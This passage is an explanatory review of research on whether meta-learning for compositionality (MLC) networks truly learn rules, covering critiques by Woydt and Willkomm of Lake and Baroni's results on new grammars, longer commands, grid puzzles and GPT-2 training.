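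The earlier one, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), pointed out that 179 of the 200 new grammars in Lake and Baroni's validation set combine their functions in a way that already occurred in training, if one ignores which word stands for which colour or function. A high score could then mean that the network recognizes a familiar set of functions and only has to work out what each word stands for.

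Woydt and colleagues also found errors that are hard to reconcile with systematic rule use. In the worst episode, where the network got 41% of the queries right, one word doubles a circle and another triples it. The doubling word appears in only one example, which combines it with the tripling word and shows six circles. Six is twice three, so a careful reader can infer that the word means doubling, but the network often treated it as another word for tripling.

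Willkomm and colleagues changed one property of the queries at a time. Their own MLC transformer scored 95.2% on the standard validation set. It got 98.4% of two-word commands right, but only 64.5% of eight-word commands, the longest in training. On nine-word commands it got 16.3%, although the correct outputs had not become longer. When the correct output was longer than eight circles, the network nearly always stopped after the eighth.

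The network's handling of rules also depended on its training. It handled new pairings of rule parts that it had practised separately, but it scored 0% on functions that only output one of their arguments. These functions are simpler than any in its training, all of which produced at least two items. The network also failed on some chains of two rules after answering both parts correctly. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it recombines familiar pieces and hasn't learned to apply rules as such.

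People make mistakes on these tasks too, and Lake and Baroni's participants got a fifth of their answers wrong. Willkomm and colleagues tested only networks on the longer commands, so we can't tell how steeply human accuracy would fall. It is hard to believe, though, that people who had learned to repeat and reverse circles couldn't leave one unchanged.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Lake and Baroni write that MLC works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone won't enable a standard network to generalize beyond them. They also report that their best network could learn some rules absent from its training. This seems at odds with the 0% result, but the outcome may depend on which rules the researchers left out.

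The grid results have the same limits. The held-out combinations in Compositional-ARC were at least new, which makes it a stricter test than most of Lake and Baroni's validation grammars. An MLC network also got 88.10% right on a more varied set of puzzles, with movements in all four directions and more colours, but this was a new network trained for that set. The method therefore works on a wider range of puzzles, but the original network's skill may not carry over to them.

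Language models trained on combined tasks didn't transfer well to new skills either. A model that He and colleagues trained to build search trees improved only slightly on trees that sort points in two dimensions, which require one more operation. Training directly on the two-dimensional trees helped much more.

Lake and Baroni suggest that developers could alternate a large language model's ordinary training with MLC episodes that keep introducing new words. Han and Padó's experiment with GPT-2 is a small step in that direction. But they trained and tested the model on the same benchmark each time, so its higher scores don't show whether practice with one set of changing rules would help with rules of a different kind.
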